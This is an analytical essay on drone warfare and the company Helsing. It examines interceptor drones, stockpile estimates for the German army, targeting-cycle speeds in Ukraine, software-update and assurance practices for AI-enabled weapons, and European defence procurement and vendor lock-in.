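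Saturation is most attractive when the defender has a few costly missiles. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed strike drone. The Munich Security Conference put its price at $20,000 to $50,000, much less than that of the missiles that shoot it down. In 2023 the best defense against it was the Gepard, a German anti-aircraft gun that the Bundeswehr had retired in 2012.

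Ukraine has since developed interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air. The main engineering problem was speed, because an interceptor must fly at 200 to 300 kilometres an hour to catch a Shahed. Beskrestnov considers interceptors the past year's major breakthrough in defending the country. German companies are developing them too. *Drone warfare* (Soric, 2026) describes AI-supported interceptors from Tytan, a Munich start-up, that are meant to stop large numbers of drones at a fraction of what missiles cost.

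Artem Moroz of Brave1 said Ukraine intercepted 89.9% of the 6,600 missiles and strike drones that Russia launched in March 2026. About 670 got through. If Ukraine reaches its target of 95%, Russia will have to launch twice as many to get the same number through.

Interceptors are themselves cheap weapons used in large numbers, so their success supports Reil's general idea of precise mass more than it supports his case for strike drones. An attacker can no longer count on the defender running out of expensive missiles, and must also exhaust a stock of interceptors that factories can replace quickly. Drones that fly far behind the front are probably the most exposed, because the defender has more time to intercept them. The crew that used the HX-2 near Pokrovsk thought its speed and agility made it harder to shoot down. However, Beskrestnov says there is still no effective countermeasure against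 fibre-optic drones close to the front.

### How many drones Europe would need

At the July 2025 press day, the Helsing team estimated how many drones the German army would need in a full-scale war with Russia, Resilience Media reports. They said they had been briefed that the army would use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day and should store enough for 60 days, or 120,000 in total. Because they expected Russia to destroy 40% to 50% of the stores in the first hours, they raised the estimate to closer to 200,000.

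The calculation is correct for the lower loss rate. If Russia destroys 40% of the stock, the army needs 200,000 to have 120,000 left (120,000 ÷ 0.6). If Russia destroys 50%, it needs 240,000.

The daily figure is also plausible, at a fifth of the reported daily use in Ukraine. But most drones used there are much cheaper than an HX-2, and at €63,000 each, a stock of 200,000 would cost about €12.6 billion. Much of that would pay for drones the planners expect to lose in storage. If better-protected or more scattered depots limited those losses to 10%, the army would need about 133,000 drones and save roughly €4.2 billion. Helsing has a commercial interest in the larger order.

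Reil estimated that deterring a land invasion of Europe would take 100,000 HX-2s. Five months after he posted that figure, his company estimated that the German army alone would need twice as many. Deterring a war may take fewer weapons than fighting one, but an enemy has less reason to be deterred if it knows the stock will run out within weeks. His promise of deterrence "once and for all" is also hard to reconcile with his view that the enemy keeps adapting.

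Neither figure is close to what Germany has approved. *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026), a dpa news agency report, says the government plans to buy tens of thousands in total. Parliament's budget committee capped spending at €1 billion per manufacturer, according to Großwald. That would buy about 16,000 HX-2s. Production is also a limit. Making Reil's 100,000 would take over eight years even at 1,000 a month, which is more than the several hundred that Helsing reported delivering in January 2026.

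Reil justifies the urgency partly by the roughly 1,500 tanks he says Russia makes or refurbishes each year. This seems to conflict with his view that tanks are losing their use, but both claims can be true if tanks are obsolete only where the defender has enough drones. Ukraine has enough, but Germany, by Zhluktenko's account, is not prepared for the kind of war Russia has learned to fight, so Russian tanks could still be dangerous in the Baltic states. The Helsing team added that a large drone attack can begin very quickly, while allied tanks may need days or weeks to arrive.

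Still, destroying tanks wouldn't require such a large order. At the invented 20% success rate, 14 drones give a better than 95% chance of destroying one tank, so destroying a year's Russian output would take 21,000 drones. A stock of 200,000 makes sense only if most of it is for trucks, guns and infantry, where the drones' price advantage over the target is much smaller. Russia's investment also raises a doubt about Reil's forecast. Its army knows drone warfare as well as any, and if it is still storing tanks for a later war, it may expect protection to improve, as Reynolds does.

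Voitko supports large stocks for a different reason. He argues that Russia can bear very heavy losses, so a small number of excellent drones would destroy many targets without winning the war. He most wants Germany to buy FPV drones and drones that drop explosives, which he credits with 80% of the Russian infantry losses. He compares FPV drones to bullets, which armies make well before they need them.

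Zhluktenko, from the same regiment, disagrees about the timing and says armies can buy drones at the last moment because the technology keeps changing. Ukraine's experience with the HF-1 gives his view some support. In November 2025, about 40% of the HF-1s Helsing had delivered were still in Ukraine's inventory, according to a German defence ministry presentation described by Kyiv Post, and the parties were converting the contract to the newer HX-2.

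## Faster targeting, faster updates and how armies buy

Stockpiled drones lose value as the enemy learns to stop them, so Zhluktenko thinks armies can buy them late. Reil would keep weapons useful by changing their software. According to Recall, he told 20VC that tanks and artillery are poorly suited to countering autonomous weapons, so armies need the "speed of software" and interconnected systems.

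The phrase "software-defined warfare" covers both the ability to find and hit targets quickly and the ability to quickly change a weapon that the enemy has learned to stop. An army can have one without the other. For example, its network might pass on targets within seconds to drones that still use last year's radio frequencies.

### Speed in battle

In a 2023 blog post, Helsing used GIS Arta, a program Ukrainian volunteers built for artillery, as an example of speed in battle. The program collects target reports from drones, soldiers' phones, radars and satellite images, and assigns each target to a suitable weapon. New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* explains that a mortar team might be assigned infantry in the open, while an artillery unit is assigned a vehicle. Helsing wrote that GIS Arta cut targeting time from 20 minutes to less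 than one.

That figure had been in circulation since at least June 2022, when the magazine article *Ukraine Conflict* gave it as a reported improvement in "some response times". New America's figure is 30 to 45 seconds at best, but it covers only the time up to the fire mission, the order to shoot. *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, from the Royal United Services Institute, gives a shell's flight time over 25 kilometres as 75 seconds and puts the practical limit for the whole cycle at about three minutes. Helsing's figure is therefore believable for choosing a gun and giving the order, but not for hitting a distant target.

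Other Ukrainian software has produced smaller gains. *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield* (Bondar, 2025), which Microsoft helped fund, gives times for Armor, which helps armoured units fire at targets they cannot see. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* relays *New York Times* reporting on Delta, the Ukrainian military's main system for combining drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images.

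| System | What the time covers | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIS Arta | "Targeting cycles" | 20 minutes | Under 1 minute | Helsing |
| Armor | Coordinating fire | 20–25 minutes | 5–7 minutes | Bondar |
| Delta | Detection to strike | About 20 minutes | 3–5 minutes | The New Voice of Ukraine |

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* gives a consistent starting point, saying that coordinating fire by hand could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer. The figures for Armor and Delta suggest that software made targeting roughly three to seven times faster, well short of twentyfold. That is still a large gain, since a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in 20 minutes but only two in four minutes.

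Much of this improvement came from connecting people and weapons, which doesn't require AI. AI helps most with the volume of video. *Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026), which urges the US Army to adopt Ukraine's targeting network, describes an operator with thirty live feeds on one screen. The Ukrainian ministry says its AI identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time and can save analysts up to 90% of the time they spend searching images. It says a person still makes the final decision to attack. As software shortens the other steps, that decision becomes a larger share of the delay, which puts more pressure on human approval. A minute's thought is 5% of a 20-minute cycle but a third of a three-minute one.

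Russia's targeting has become faster too. Its forces struggled in the first year of the full-scale invasion and then steadily improved, according to CEPA, an American think tank. At their best, Russian artillery units could complete the cycle in three minutes, though others took 30. According to Forces News, a 2026 RUSI report found that Russia's improvements in finding and striking targets had not won it a greater foothold in the war. Faster targeting has made movement near the front extremely dangerous, but neither army gains much ground from it when both have it.

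### How long an advantage lasts

Helsing's engineers first try changes to a drone in simulation, where they can test many cheaply. They then run the software on real hardware and send the drone to the front, where they learn what the simulation missed, and revise the code. Reil told 20VC that this made development extremely fast, but that some things only show up in hardware, particularly in a war zone such as Ukraine. The HF-1, which reportedly improved after soldiers complained, is an example of this process.

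Software can also arrive late even when it is quick to write. Reil said that if he had known how soon the full-scale war would come, Helsing would have focused earlier on electronic warfare and on drones that could operate without satellite navigation or a radio link.

Helsing's blog post said armies must close gaps "within days, not years". Hit rates give some idea of how fast the enemy adapts. Ukraine's armed forces gave RUSI researchers figures for GMLRS, the guided rocket that HIMARS launchers fire. Nearly 70% of the rockets hit in 2022, around 30% in 2023–2024 and often about 8% in 2025, close to halving every year, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Excalibur shells declined faster, losing most of their accuracy within a year. Both declines took months or years and happened despite any updates the makers supplied.

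Cheap drones probably go out of date sooner. *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that drew on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and officials, found that central purchasing can take months. By then, a product's specifications may no longer match what soldiers at the front need.

Starlink is the best example of a rapid software fix. Bondar cites a US Space Force commander who said Russia had tried to jam it and failed, largely because of Starlink's design and SpaceX's quick updates. Fibre-optic drones are the best counterexample, because Ukraine struggled to produce them in quantity and software updates could not supply the cable or the factories to make it.

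How much an army gains from frequent updates depends on how quickly the enemy adapts. Suppose each update restores a weapon's full effectiveness, which then declines steadily until the next update. The table shows the average effectiveness over time for two invented rates of decline.

| Time between updates | Effect halves every year | Effect halves every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 99% | 92% |
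| 1 month | 97% | 72% |
| 1 year | 72% | 12% |
| 2 years | 54% | 6% |

Weekly updates are hardly better than monthly ones if the enemy takes a year to halve a weapon's effect, as Russia roughly did with GMLRS. They are much better if the enemy takes a month, and a weapon updated every two years is then close to useless. Reil's claim that the side with faster software ends up ahead is most convincing for radios and navigation, where a new countermeasure may itself be only a software change, and less convincing where the response requires a missile battery or a cable factory.

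### Testing a weapon that keeps changing

The table's figures also depend on every update working. If 2% of updates contained a serious fault, an army that updated weekly would have a 65% chance of at least one such fault in a year, compared with 22% for one that updated monthly. A fault could also reach every drone at once.

Armed forces guard against this with assurance, the work of showing that a system is safe and performs as required. Six days after Reil's interview came out, Helsing published *Software-defined assurance* (2024), a white paper arguing that the current process slows innovation. Hardware and software are usually approved together and may not be assessed again until an upgrade ten years later.

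Helsing wants approval to become continuous. An army would first define a fixed interface between a weapon's hardware and its software, so that engineers could test new code without repeating every test of the airframe. Each version would then go through automated tests on real and simulated data, and a failure would block its release. The first approval could cover a narrow set of conditions, with others added as they became relevant. For example, a drone that navigates by camera might be approved for summer farmland before anyone had tested it over snow. In service, the software would record its own performance, including any use outside the approved conditions, and engineers would use the records to improve the next version.

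AI makes this harder because many standard checks assume that programmers wrote the software line by line, whereas an AI model learns its behaviour from data. Retraining it to recognise a new vehicle might make it worse at recognising an old one. The white paper admits that neither military nor civilian standards handle such rapid retraining well. It also says nobody can test every way several autonomous systems might interact, and proposes exposing them to many simulated situations instead.

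Helsing's proposal is sensible, but it relies on simulation, and Reil's own loop exists because simulation misses things. An automated test can catch a fault only if one of its scenarios would reveal it. An army also has reason to approve radio changes in days but take much longer over changes to target recognition, because a bad radio change may waste a drone, while a bad change to target recognition may kill civilians. The white paper leaves room for this by calling for an explicit trade-off between speed and reliability.

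Helsing's most useful recommendation is that governments should own the simulations, the test data and the definitions of operating conditions. Helsing argues that this would let many companies deliver approved systems. Government ownership would also let an army test an update against situations the supplier had never seen.

### What Reil asks of governments

Reil wants governments to spend 20% of their equipment budgets on new defence companies. In December 2024, he put the share at less than 1%. A country that spends €20 billion a year on equipment would then spend at least €4 billion of it on new companies, instead of less than €200 million. Helsing would be among the companies most likely to benefit.

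He argues that an official who buys from an established company is less likely to lose their job if the project fails, so even officials who want to innovate have a reason not to. Purchasing rules are also poorly suited to weapons that an army can use only once. A quota would make it riskier for officials to ignore new companies. But it would reward a company for being new, whether or not its weapons were better, and a ministry short of good candidates might buy poor ones to meet the target. Governments would also have to decide when a company stops being new, a question that would soon come up with Helsing, which is valued at $18 billion.

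Reil also thinks companies should deliver a new system in eight months to two years, whereas governments often take years to fund and develop one. Companies would pay for the development themselves, as Helsing does for almost all of its products, and then sell the result. He criticises some prime contractors for spending less than 5% of their budgets on research and development. The contractors could answer that governments usually pay them to develop weapons to order.

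When a company funds its own research, an army can try the finished product before committing to buy it, and investors bear the loss if the product fails. However, the company decides what to develop and must recover its costs in the price. Only companies with a lot of capital can work this way, which helps Helsing against smaller rivals as well as against the prime contractors.

Reil fears a "Tesla moment" in defence. It would do more harm there than it did in the car industry, because a Western army could face large numbers of autonomous weapons from an enemy with fewer ethical limits.

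The comparison is imperfect because car buyers could try a Tesla and switch, while arms makers sell mainly to governments. Governments can keep buying an outdated weapon for years because peacetime gives little proof that it is outdated. That makes Reil's warning more serious but his forecast of disruption less certain. Reil himself expects the future market to look much like today's, with many suppliers and a small number of prime contractors, very few of them new.

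Governments have moved some way towards Reil's position. In October 2025 he said countries had begun to speed up procurement in a way they had not a year earlier. Resilience Media reports that at the same event his investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg said Sweden had reserved part of its budget for modern defence technology and Greece was considering something similar. Germany plans to raise defence spending to 3.5% of GDP by 2029. EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the German armed forces aim to begin introducing AI-enabled systems in 2027.

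Germany's first strike drone orders from Helsing and Stark, worth about €540 million together, are a large change for such young companies, but they amount to far less than 20% of Germany's equipment spending. Smaller companies still struggle to get from early funding to a large order, a gap that RUSI's *A Zeitenwende for German Defence Finance?* calls the "valley of death". Reil describes the same gap between innovation projects, which offer small sums to prove an idea, and official procurement programmes, which run for years and require security, legal and government-relations staff that few start-ups have.

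### A few large companies or many small ones

Reil concludes from this gap that Europe needs a few large new companies. He complains that European founders are content to sell a business for $100 million. He says investors' best opportunity is in companies that already have scale, official programmes and a role in current conflicts, a description that fits Helsing.

Reil's October 2025 prediction that 80% of Europe's defence start-ups would fail is too recent to judge, and he set no date for it. Some consolidation has begun. In November 2026 Onodrim raised $300 million at a valuation of $1.3 billion to buy smaller defence technology firms. But investors are still funding new start-ups, and those that larger firms buy for a good price should not be counted as failures.

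Ukraine has done almost the opposite of what Reil recommends. CSIS reports that the government gave nearly 700 military units their own procurement budgets to buy directly from manufacturers. Soldiers can then complain directly to the engineers who built their drones, whereas such feedback almost never reached manufacturers under the traditional central system. This is Reil's improvement loop without a large company in the middle, and Ukraine has built millions of drones this way. It also fits Reil's view, based on his own firm, that three or four exceptional people often make the best software team.

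The Ukrainian model has serious drawbacks. The public version of the government's marketplace offers more than 550 types of uncrewed system, and many cannot share data with Delta. Units tend to buy from makers they already know and may miss better products. The defence ministry has poor information about what its own forces use, which makes it harder to place the large orders that would let a good manufacturer expand. These problems are arguments for consolidation, and CSIS considers them a threat to Ukraine's ability to keep up with Russian production.

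Ukraine is trying to use shared software to fix the problem without needing a few dominant manufacturers. Denys Shmyhal, as defence minister, signed a decree to introduce Delta at all levels and said it would become "the only source for all data exchange" in the armed forces, according to Janes. In 2025 the ministry was also planning to let soldiers report drone faults through Army+, an app with more than 800,000 users. A soldier would enter the drone's serial number and choose the problem from a list, and the report would go directly to the drone's maker.

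This weakens Reil's case for large companies. Many of the benefits he expects from them come from common data, common standards and orders big enough to plan around, and a government can supply all three. The case for large companies is stronger for combat aircraft, which need years of investment and extensive testing. For small drones, Ukraine's experience supports having many makers, provided their products can work together.

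### Who controls the updates

Frequent updates make an army depend on whoever writes them. A drone that needs a software change every month may not stay useful after its manufacturer closes, while a howitzer can if the army has shells and spare parts. If Reil is right that most start-ups will fail, an army that buys from them risks owning weapons that nobody maintains. A large company is more likely to survive, but it can charge more once an army has no practical alternative.

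Ukraine already relies heavily on foreign technology companies. SpaceX's updates kept Starlink working, and Microsoft helped move government data centres abroad. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes Ukraine's partnership with Palantir and calls former Google head Eric Schmidt's military start-up a key player in the army's adoption of AI. These companies have helped Ukraine greatly, but Ukrainian units' interest in drones that don't need Starlink shows why an army might want a second option.

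Helsing presents its Clarity targeting software as an answer to such worries. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Helsing Clarity aims to 'connect what is seen to what is struck'*, the software runs on infrastructure that the customer owns and can connect to weapons from any maker. Helsing is pitching it to European governments that want control over their military software, and France's domestic intelligence service is already dropping Palantir.

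An army that owns the servers controls its data, but it may still need Helsing to change the AI models. The white paper warns that "vendor lock-in, both technical and commercial" could limit the benefits of better software. Ukraine has reduced that risk by keeping important data under government control. Its defence ministry gives Ukrainian developers access to five million labelled images from combat missions, so a new company can train a model without first buying data from an established one. A government considering Clarity could ask for something similar, including the right to have another company retrain the models if it falls out with Helsing. When Helsing launched Clarity in November 2026, it did not disclose whether any military was using the software.
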